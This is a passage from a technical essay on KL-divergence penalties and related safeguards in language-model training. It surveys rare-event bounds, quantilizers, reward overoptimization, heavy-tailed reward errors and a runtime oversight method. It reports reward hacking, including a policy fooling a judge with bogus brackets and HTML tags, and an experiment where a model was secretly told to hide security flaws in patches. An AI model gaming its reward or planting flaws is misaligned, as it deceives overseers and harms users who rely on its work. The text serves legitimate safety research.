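The formula for $\pi^*$ has the same shape as Bayes' rule, in which a prior probability times the strength of the evidence gives a posterior probability. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that this is the right way to understand the penalty. The baseline is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the trained policy approximates the posterior. For two responses $a$ and $b$,

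$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\rho(a)}{\rho(b)} \times e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

In the example, the baseline is 700 times as likely to give the most common response as the rare one. With $\beta = 1$, the evidence multiplies the rare response's relative odds by 22,000, making it about 31 times as likely as the most common response. With $\beta = 5$, the most common response is still about 95 times as likely as the rare one.

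Korbak and colleagues contrast this with training on reward alone, where the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output. They note that this happens even with a perfect reward, because maximizing reward alone gives no credit for variety. Treating the baseline as a prior prevents this collapse, since one piece of evidence rarely justifies discarding everything else the baseline had learned.

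A drift penalty appeals for safety because a dangerous behaviour with a tiny prior needs strong evidence in its favour, but how strong depends on $\beta$. A one-in-a-million behaviour must outscore everything else by $\beta \ln 1{,}000{,}000$, or about $13.8\,\beta$, to reach even odds. With the $\beta$ of 0.1 from the news-summary experiment, the required lead is about 1.4 standard deviations of the original model's scores. A flawed reward model could easily make an error of that size.

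The comparison with Bayes' rule is also loose. In ordinary Bayesian inference, a model of how the data arose determines the strength of the evidence, whereas in KL-penalized training the designer sets it by choosing $\beta$. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives limited guidance on that choice. They also distinguish two ways to fail. The target policy $\pi^*$ may not reflect what people want, or training may not come close to it. A guarantee about $\pi^*$ does not address the second problem.

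### How much a KL budget allows

A different guarantee applies to whatever policy training actually produces, provided someone has measured its divergence from the baseline. Pick any set of outputs, such as all those that contain working instructions for a weapon. Let $p$ be the probability that the baseline produces one of them and $q$ the probability that the trained policy does. The KL divergence splits into parts:

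$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho) = q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p} + q K_{\text{in}} + (1-q) K_{\text{out}}$$

$K_{\text{in}}$ is the divergence between the two models' choices among the dangerous outputs, and $K_{\text{out}}$ is the same for the rest. Neither can be negative, so dropping them gives a bound:

$$q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p} \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)$$

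Solving for $q$ gives the highest probability that a given amount of drift allows.

| KL divergence (nats) | Ceiling if the baseline's rate is one in a million | Ceiling if it is one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 4.3% |
| 10 | 76% | 39% |
| 13.8 | 100% | 52.5% |

In the top row, a policy that has drifted by only 0.01 nats could still do the dangerous thing about 1,600 times as often as the baseline. At 10 nats, the target that Ziegler and colleagues set for cheerful continuations, the bound rules out very little.

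A cleaner baseline helps only modestly. Making the behaviour a million times rarer in the baseline lowers the ceiling at 1 nat from 9.5 to 4.3 percent, because the drift needed to reach a given $q$ grows with the logarithm of $1/p$.

These ceilings are the lowest that the KL divergence alone can guarantee, because a policy can reach them by making the dangerous outputs more likely as a group and keeping everything else in proportion. The formula for $\pi^*$ produces such a policy if the reward model gives the dangerous outputs a higher score and treats all others alike, so this one kind of reward error can produce the worst case.

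Developers usually average the divergence over many prompts, so the bound applies to the average rate of the behaviour. On about one prompt in 1,400, a policy with an average divergence of 0.01 nats could always do something the baseline does one time in a million, if it matched the baseline on all the other prompts.

### From penalty strength to a budget

However, developers set $\beta$, and training then determines the divergence. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) connect the two for models trained against a *verifier*, an automated checker that accepts or rejects each answer. A *hack* is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, such as code that passes the available tests but fails on other inputs.

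Their argument takes one line. Suppose the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, with an acceptance rate of $p_0$ and zero divergence, so its penalized objective is $p_0$. Under idealized training that follows the exact gradient, the objective never falls. If the acceptance rate is later $p_t$ and the divergence is $K$, then $p_t - \beta K \ge p_0$, and

$$K \le \frac{p_t - p_0}{\beta} \le \frac{1 - p_0}{\beta}$$

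Real training is noisier, but the inequality holds for any policy that does at least as well as the baseline on the penalized objective. A developer can check that condition after training.

Moya and colleagues then use Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that no event's probability can change by more than $\sqrt{K/2}$. For a baseline that passes 40 percent of the time, including 1 percent of the time through hacks, and with $\beta = 1$, the divergence can't exceed 0.6 nats. Pinsker's inequality then caps the hack rate at about 56 percent, and the tighter rare-event bound caps it at about 25 percent. If training reached $\pi^*$ exactly, the hack rate would be only 1.6 percent. The bounds are higher because we don't know how close training came to $\pi^*$.

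Moya and colleagues also prove a limit that applies at any penalty strength. A KL penalty restricts how much the policy changes but does not affect whether the change is for better or worse. Suppose the verifier accepts two kinds of answer, A and B. In one world, the A answers are correct and the B answers are hacks; in another, the reverse is true. The verifier returns the same results in both worlds, the penalty has the same value, and training ends at the same policy. If training made hacks rarer in the first world, it made correct answers rarer in the second. Therefore, neither the penalty nor any other rule based only on the verifier and the policy can guarantee fewer hacks without a loss of correct answers.

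In the three-response example, a $\beta$ of 5 likewise holds the rare response under 1 percent whether it is nonsense or the best answer available. The result concerns guarantees, so a penalty may still work well on a particular task. To get a guarantee, Moya and colleagues add audits, in which someone finds out whether a sample of accepted answers is correct. In their language-model experiment, a correction based on audits reduced hacks and increased correct answers.

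The bound that anchoring places on harm implies a low hack rate only if the baseline's own hack rate is low and the learned component diverges little from the baseline.

### Capping each output instead of the average

KL divergence is an average, so a policy can stay within a limit on it while making one rare output much more likely. A cap on the ratio $\pi(y)/\rho(y)$ prevents this. Jessica Taylor proposed one such method, the *quantilizer*, while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which announced it in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer ranks the baseline's possible actions by measured reward and picks at random from the top fraction $f$ (the top tenth if $f = 0.1$), weighted by the baseline's probabilities.

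No action can then become more than $1/f$ times as likely as it was under the baseline. If each action $a$ has some hidden cost $c(a) \ge 0$ that the measured reward leaves out, it follows that

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{f}\sum_a \rho(a)\,c(a)$$

A 0.1-quantilizer causes at most ten times as much harm as the baseline on average, whatever the hidden harm is, so nobody has to identify the dangerous actions in advance. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, where a random choice is very likely safe. Taylor also proved that the quantilizer earns the most measured reward of all policies with the same bound on harm.

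*Best-of-n* sampling is a related practical method that draws $n$ outputs from the baseline, scores them and returns the best. It can return a dangerous output only if at least one of the $n$ draws was dangerous, so the probability of returning one is at most $n$ times the baseline's. With 16 draws, a behaviour that has a one-in-a-million chance under the baseline has at most a 16-in-a-million chance.

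For years, researchers calculated the divergence of best-of-n from its baseline as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.84 nats for 16 draws. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula gives only an upper limit. If the baseline is a fair coin flip and heads scores higher, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats, regardless of the number of draws. The formula is nearly exact when each possible output is improbable, as with long texts.

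If we know only that a policy has drifted by 1.84 nats, a one-in-a-million behaviour could now occur up to 16.5 percent of the time. Knowing that the policy is best-of-16 lowers that ceiling by a factor of about ten thousand, to 0.0016 percent.

The three-response example shows the same difference between policies that have drifted almost equally far:

| Policy | Response with reward 0 | Response with reward 1 | Rare response with reward 10 | Average reward | KL (nats) |
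|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70% | 29.9% | 0.1% | 0.31 | 0 |
| KL penalty, β = 1.66 | 42.2% | 32.9% | 24.9% | 2.82 | 1.19 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 0% | 99% | 1% | 1.09 | 1.21 |
| Best of 16 | 0.3% | 98.1% | 1.6% | 1.14 | 1.19 |

Drift in the KL-penalized policy makes the rare response about 250 times as likely, while the capped policies mostly stop giving the worst response. The caps miss most of the available gain if the reward of 10 is genuine, but avoid most of the damage if it is an error.

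*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the quantilizer's guarantee holds only if actions are not much better than their measured reward suggests. If hidden effects can be enormously good as well as enormously bad, a baseline may look harmless only because the two cancel out. Selecting the top tenth of the baseline's actions could then keep the harms and lose the benefits, so only exact imitation of the baseline retains a guarantee.

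Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games with flawed rewards. One rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, which a reinforcement learner exploited by falling over. The quantilizers had higher true scores than the reinforcement learners in all three games. The strictest quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. The theoretical guarantee applied to only one of the three games, a pinball game where quantilizers did worse than imitation.

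The post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* is sceptical that such methods add much. It treats best-of-n sampling from a language model as an approximate quantilizer and argues that whatever makes the result more capable than the baseline also makes it more dangerous. Sampling also takes a lot of computation, since sixteen draws need sixteen times as much as one. A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than unrestricted optimizers, not safer than the baseline. That seems right, and it narrows the case for a cap to situations where the baseline is already safe and nearly good enough.

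Caps also compound over a series of decisions. If a system applies a 0.1-quantilizer separately to six consecutive decisions, a particular sequence of six can become up to a million times more likely. Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. An agent that takes hundreds of actions per task would need a cap on the whole sequence, and best-of-n would then require carrying out or simulating the entire task $n$ times.

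### Where the penalty came from

Most of the people who developed KL penalties were not trying to bound harm. Dymetman traces the KL-penalized objective to work on optimal control by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007. *Sequence Tutor* used the penalty in 2016 to keep reinforcement learning from overwriting what a trained network had learned from data, and Ziegler and colleagues applied it to training with human feedback in 2019. Korbak and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the method was popular but the reason for the penalty was not widely understood.

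Some of the most persuasive evidence for anchoring came from the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe, and they can rarely succeed without cooperating. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they signal their intentions through moves. An agent that learns by playing against itself can become very good at cooperating with copies of itself, using conventions that no human uses.

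In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a network to imitate human players and used it as an anchor. Their method, piKL, searches for strong moves each turn with a penalty of $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the anchor. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the agent predicted human moves about as accurately as the imitator and scored 1.4 times as much. With $\lambda = 0.001$, it scored about 5 percent higher than search with no anchor and predicted human moves more accurately. The weak penalty improved play because the other players in the test imitated humans.

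Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, built the anchor into training as well. They entered two versions of their agent, Diplodocus, in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. An even split of the score would give each player about 14 percent. The two versions averaged 27 and 26 percent and ranked first and third among participants who had played at least five games. DORA, an agent trained by self-play without human data, averaged 13 percent and came 32nd of 43. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and each named a Diplodocus agent as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

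Bakhtin and colleagues warn that the error margins are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans. They are also too wide to distinguish it clearly from an agent that averaged 23 percent and was trained only to respond well to imitated human play.

A comparison outside the tournament gives more direct evidence about anchoring. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained an agent that started from human imitation but had no penalty for drifting from it. During training, its play moved away from human play and it became worse at predicting human moves. In games among a mixed population of agents, it averaged 15 percent, against 28 and 29 percent for the anchored versions.

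But the penalties in these agents were far too weak to guarantee the closeness the researchers observed. Jacob and colleagues prove that with enough search, piKL's divergence from its anchor is at most the largest possible reward divided by $\lambda$. Diplomacy scores run from 0 to 1, so $\lambda = 0.1$ gives a limit of 10 nats per decision and $\lambda = 0.001$ gives 1,000. After the opening turn, Diplodocus chose its own moves with a $\lambda$ of 0.0001. The same formula would give a limit of 10,000 nats, although 13.8 nats are enough to make a move certain when the anchor gives it a one-in-a-million chance.

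## The view that the penalty measures the wrong thing

Some researchers agree that a trained policy should stay near its baseline but think that KL divergence over outputs measures nearness poorly. A policy that has learned to write better answers and one that has learned to fool the reward model can have the same KL divergence from the baseline.

### Reward overoptimization

Finding out when training against a reward model stops helping requires measuring true reward, which normally means paying people for many judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI avoided that expense by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used 90,000 of those labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.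 They then optimized policies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

The gold score rose at first, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Researchers call this *reward overoptimization*. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two simple formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

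Here $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants, which differ between the two methods. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting value at $d = a/b$, so a policy with four times the divergence at the peak has lost the whole gain. For reinforcement learning, the whole gain is lost at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so they could be optimized further before the gold score fell. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data on up to 1,000 draws, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000 draws.

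Most of Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. When they added penalties of various strengths, a policy's gold score still depended only on how far it had diverged, so a penalized run did no better than an unpenalized run at the same divergence. The penalized run did have a higher proxy score at that divergence, as expected from the theory, but the extra proxy reward did not raise the gold score. They compared the penalty's effect to early stopping and warned that it might depend heavily on training settings.

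They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for a similar improvement, and they concluded that KL is not a suitable measure for comparing how much two methods have optimized. Some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting either reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little divergence.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) later found the same hump in methods that have no separate reward model. They trained models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods at seven penalty strengths, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. Quality rose and then fell as divergence grew, and runs with loose limits often peaked after a quarter of the training data. The formula for reinforcement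 learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well. Tight limits also had a drawback, because a model's implied reward tracked summary length more closely when the KL budget was smaller. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with little room to change relies on the simplest feature that separates good examples from bad ones.

The evidence is mixed on whether the penalty does more than stop training early. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a 2026 paper, supports the 2022 finding. In its experiments, an 8-billion-parameter policy trained against a 14-billion-parameter judge, with penalty strengths from 0 to 0.1. Reward hacking, as measured by a stronger judge, was similar at every strength.

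*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result. The researchers trained models to follow general instructions and stopped each run early based on its win rate during training. Their 3-billion-parameter model beat the reference answers 44.2 percent of the time without a penalty and 52.8 percent with a KL penalty. If the penalty were only a form of early stopping, it should have added little to runs that already stopped early. The comparison somewhat favours the penalty, because the researchers tuned its strength, while the unpenalized runs had no such setting to tune.

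Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, keep the KL budget but argue that its size should depend on how much preference data the reward model has seen. In their model, true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the budget in nats, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, further divergence can't raise the ceiling and risks overoptimization. If every answer is relevant ($p = 1$), 600 comparisons justify a budget of about 7 nats and 300,000 justify about 13. That is 500 times the data for a ceiling only 37 percent higher.

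Aouad and colleagues ran experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best achievable gold score grew roughly with the square root of $\log M$, as predicted, though for the smallest proxy $\log M$ itself fitted about as well. They selected or reweighted answers from the baseline instead of training a policy, so the rule still needs to be tested in real training.

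### Heavy-tailed errors

That formula limits how much true reward can be gained within a KL budget, but not how much false reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, under some conditions, false reward can grow without limit even within a tiny budget. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

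The measured reward is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the reward model's error. The argument depends on how quickly large errors become rare among the baseline's outputs. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds $t$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-kt}$.

Suppose the error exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-2}$, for any $t$ above 1. The baseline then produces an output with an error above one million once in a trillion times. Now build a new policy that produces such outputs 0.1 percent of the time and keeps everything else in proportion. Its divergence from the baseline is

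$$0.001\,\log\frac{0.001}{10^{-12}} + 0.999\,\log\frac{0.999}{1 - 10^{-12}} \approx 0.0207 - 0.0010 \approx 0.02 \text{ nats}$$

The average measured reward has risen by at least $0.001 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 1{,}000$. The other 99.9 percent of outputs are as good as before, so unless the new outputs are extraordinarily good, the policy is no better than the baseline.

The general proof repeats this step with higher and higher thresholds. To add at least $c$ to the average, pick a threshold $t$ and give the outputs above it a total probability of $c/t$. If the baseline gives them probability $p_t$, the cost in KL is at most about

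$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{p_t}$$

With $p_t = t^{-2}$, the logarithm is $2\log t$, which grows much more slowly than $t$, so the penalty shrinks toward zero as the threshold rises. The gain stays at $c$ or more. With an exponential tail, $p_t = e^{-t}$, the logarithm equals $t$ and cancels the $t$ in the denominator, so the penalty is about $c$ nats at any threshold.

| Errors above | New probability | Gain in measured reward | KL with tail $t^{-2}$ (nats) | KL with tail $e^{-t}$ (nats) |
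|---|---|---|---|---|
| One million | 1 in 1,000 | at least 1,000 | 0.02 | about 1,000 |
| One billion | 1 in a million | at least 1,000 | 0.00003 | about 1,000 |
| One trillion | 1 in a billion | at least 1,000 | 0.00000003 | about 1,000 |

With the exponential tail, no policy could gain more than about 0.21 from 0.02 nats of KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues also prove the general result that if the tail is light, a limit on KL divergence limits the average reward, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the divergence falls to zero.

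The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty also fails when tails are heavy. If the tail falls off as $t^{-2}$, the normalizing constant $Z$ in that formula is infinite for every $\beta$. No best policy exists, because for any policy, another scores higher.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. In the worked case, the policy would have to discover outputs that the baseline writes once in a trillion attempts, and it could reach them only gradually, through smaller errors. Kwa and colleagues think the failure is most likely when training code caps the divergence or adjusts $\beta$ to hold it at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. A developer can rule out this failure by clipping the measured reward, but clipping can introduce another error. For example, it can give a trading system the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one, so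 the system isn't trained to distinguish them.

Kwa and colleagues then measured the tails of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and with Starling they also scored 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Next they used an attack algorithm to search for text that Starling would overrate. The best string it found was so improbable under the chat model that a model writing it 1 percent of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.026.

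This is good evidence against a tail like $t^{-2}$ in Starling, because 16,000 samples from such a tail would typically include a value above 100. It is weaker evidence about rarer failures, since a reward model could behave well on 16,000 samples and still give absurd scores to a kind of text that turns up once in ten million. The researchers also measured the whole reward rather than the error in it, and they could search only a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) treats the heaviness of the tail as varying from prompt to prompt. If so, a pooled sample could hide a few prompts with heavy tails.

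If reward models do have light tails, something else must explain the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true reward without limit. They suspect that real errors depend on quality. For example, a reward model might be exact on very good and very bad answers but noisy on middling ones. Selecting for extremely high scores would then mostly pick middling answers whose errors happened to raise their scores. Such dependence seems the better explanation of the overoptimization observed so far, which makes the heavy-tail theorem mainly a warning about reward models that nobody has tested.

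One proposed repair keeps the anchor and changes the divergence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order. At order 2 it is

$$D_2(\pi\,\|\,\rho) = \log \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\rho(y)}$$

The order-2 Rényi divergence squares $\pi$, so it heavily penalizes a huge increase in a tiny probability. In the worked case it is about 13.8 nats, compared with 0.02 for KL, and it stays at 13.8 in every row of the table. The paper proves that limiting the Rényi divergence limits the gain in measured reward for tails that fall like $e^{-t^\theta}$, including heavy ones with $\theta$ below 1. The proof doesn't extend to power laws such as $t^{-2}$.

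To test the idea, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on reward scores raised to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which makes the tails heavy. The score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty. Higher-order Rényi penalties gave a steadier relationship between the two scores. The researchers call this a stress test because common open reward models look light-tailed on familiar prompts.

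### Penalizing where a policy ends up

Another objection, which applies even when rewards are well behaved, is that small changes in each action can add up to a very different outcome when a system takes many actions in a row. Suppose a policy moves some quantity up or down by one unit at every step. The baseline moves it up half the time, and the trained policy moves it up 55 percent of the time. The divergence is only 0.005 nats per step, but after 400 steps the baseline's total is usually within 20 units of zero, while the trained policy's total averages 40.

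*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows this happening in a simulator of diabetes treatment. The measured reward counted the cost of insulin. A trained policy gave slightly less insulin than the baseline at each step, so its actions stayed close to the baseline's, but the patient's glucose level went far outside the healthy range.

They propose to compare the *occupancy measures* of the two policies. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of its time that it spends in each situation taking each action, with later steps counting for less. Their measure of drift is the chi-squared divergence between these shares:

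$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_0(s,a)} - 1$$

where $\mu_\pi$ belongs to the trained policy and $\mu_0$ to the baseline. Like the order-2 Rényi divergence, it squares the new probabilities, so it too is severe on behaviour that the baseline almost never shows.

The choice comes from a theorem. Let $r$ be the correlation between measured and true reward over everything the baseline does, and express both gains in standard deviations. Then

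$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{measured gain} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Suppose measured and true reward have a correlation of 0.8, and a policy drops half of what the baseline does and does the other half twice as often, which gives $\chi^2 = 1$. If the policy's measured reward has risen by one standard deviation, its true reward has risen by at least half a standard deviation. With $\chi^2 = 4$ and the same measured gain, the bound is negative, so it doesn't guarantee any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, in general, almost no penalty on action probabilities can support a bound like this.

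They tested the idea on tasks with a known flaw in the measured reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

| Task | Baseline | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
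| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training without a penalty was disastrous in every case, and a KL penalty on actions prevented the disaster. But in the glucose and pandemic tasks, the KL penalty gave essentially no improvement over the baseline. The occupancy penalty achieved about 86 percent of the available gain in the glucose task, but only about 11 percent in the pandemic task. These figures are for the best penalty strength in each case, which the researchers identified by looking at the true reward, something a developer in the field can't do.

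For a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt, occupancy and action probabilities are equivalent, so the only remaining choice is between chi-squared and KL, and it made little difference. The chi-squared penalty reached 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, with a standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs. Kwa and colleagues point out that switching to occupancy while keeping KL would not solve the heavy-tail problem.

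Defenders of KL can reply that it is far easier to compute. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual estimate, which needs only the difference between two log-probabilities for each token. It doesn't require a record of which situations the baseline visits or a model of what an output will cause. Nobody can calculate an occupancy divergence directly in a large task. Laidlaw and colleagues had to train a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, updating it alternately with the policy, and errors in that network become errors in the penalty.

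The defenders can also sum KL over the whole episode instead of averaging it. In the example with 400 steps, the total is 2 nats, which a developer would notice. But the total also grows with changes that don't affect where the policy ends up, such as switching between two routes to the same place, and over a long task these changes could use up the budget.

### Penalizing steep rewards

Ackermann and colleagues drop the comparison with the baseline. They argue that reward hacking often means climbing a narrow peak in the measured reward. For example, a wrong answer with one peculiar format gets a high score, while nearly identical answers get low ones. True quality rarely changes so abruptly, so a sharp change in reward suggests that the reward model is wrong there.

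Their method, *gradient regularization*, maximizes

$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla_\phi J(\phi) \rVert^2$$

where $\phi$ stands for the policy's weights, $J$ for its average measured reward and $\gamma$ for the strength of the penalty. The second term is large where a small change in the weights would change the reward a lot, so training favours flatter regions. To estimate its effect, the code computes the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it, computes the gradient again and compares the two. In one mathematics experiment, this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a minor cost when generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

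The table compares the method to a KL penalty on two tasks. For instruction following, it shows the win rate against reference answers, and for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it shows accuracy. A fixed rule checked the answers in some of the GSM8K runs, and in others a small language model that was given the correct answer judged them.

| Task | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
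|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions | 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, rule | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics, rule | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Mathematics, judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The hacking was clearest in the runs with a judge. Training without a penalty reduced the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 37.5 percent to 1.9 percent. In a similar run with the smaller model, the policy learned to fool the judge with unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags. The gradient also grew as the hacking began, which could warn developers even when they don't know the true reward.

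When a rule checked the answers, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points. The reward had less error for the penalty to guard against, and the penalty kept the model close to a baseline that solved only 3 percent of the problems.

These models are small, and Ackermann and colleagues report repeated runs only for the 1.5-billion-parameter instruction task and the 0.5-billion-parameter mathematics tasks. The supporting theory assumes that outputs vary continuously, but text is discrete. They also acknowledge that a reward model might be wrong over a broad, flat region, where their penalty would steer training toward the error.

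The larger difference from anchoring is that a gradient penalty lets the policy move any distance from its baseline. It can improve the average answer, but it doesn't limit how often the policy does something the baseline almost never does, whereas the rare-event bound on KL divergence does. A developer can combine a gradient penalty with a KL penalty, since each is a separate term in the objective. The table doesn't cover that combination because Ackermann and colleagues ran gradient regularization without a KL penalty.

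### Penalizing departures from a safe action

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, measure departures by what overseers think of them. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, works after training, while an agent is in use. The point of comparison is a fallback action $a_0$, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. Several overseers, which can be smaller models or simple rules, score every action that the agent proposes. The penalty on an action is the total difference between its scores and those of the fallback:

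$$\Delta(a) = \sum_i \lvert q_i(a) - q_i(a_0) \rvert$$

The system then takes the action with the highest value of $U(a) - \lambda\,\Delta(a)$, where $U$ is the agent's own rating and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the system is. Because the penalty uses absolute differences, it also applies to an action that every overseer prefers to the fallback.

Nobody has to guess $\lambda$ in advance. After each action the system learns the loss $\ell$, which is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise in the simplest case, and updates

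$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\,(\ell - \alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the violation rate that the designers will tolerate and $\eta$ is a step size. Violations make the system more cautious and safe actions relax it.

The guarantee follows from simple bookkeeping. Above some level $\bar\lambda$ the system always takes the fallback, which by assumption does no harm, so $\lambda$ can never climb past $\bar\lambda + \eta$. Since $\lambda$ records the running excess of violations over the target, that excess is limited too. If $\lambda$ starts at $\lambda_0$, then after $T$ actions

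$$\text{average loss} \;\le\; \alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{T}$$

This holds for any sequence of situations, including one that an adversary has chosen.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each problem, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. Half the time, the researchers secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. They scored the patches using ten calls to a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and used the least thorough patch as the fallback.

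| Policy | Patches with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The violation rates stayed close to their targets, but the overseers seem to have contributed little. A system that ignored them, used the most thorough patch on a random 9 percent of the problems and used the fallback on the rest should also let flaws through 5 percent of the time. It would solve about 13.5 percent of the problems, or two or three fewer out of 300 than the tested system. At the looser target, the tested system's advantage over random choice is about four problems. Most of the safety came from feedback on which patches had contained a flaw, which the experimenters could provide because they had planted the flaws.

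The overseers made more of a difference in a text adventure game that tempts players to lie, steal and betray. With a target of 15 percent, the agent's rate of avoidable ethical violations was 12.7 percent, compared with 21.5 percent without oversight. Its reward was about the same, at 55.5 with oversight and 54.0 without. Choosing at random between the unrestricted agent's action and the safest action would have earned about 46 at the same violation rate.

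The method measures something closer to harm than a KL penalty does, but it needs overseers that can recognize harm, a harmless fallback in every situation and quick feedback on what went wrong. A KL penalty needs none of these. A developer could also use both, by applying the oversight method to a model that a KL penalty has already kept near its baseline. Overman and Bayati say that their method isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. It becomes more cautious only after a violation, and a target of 5 percent allows one violation in every twenty actions.

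## The view that the baseline does not deserve the trust

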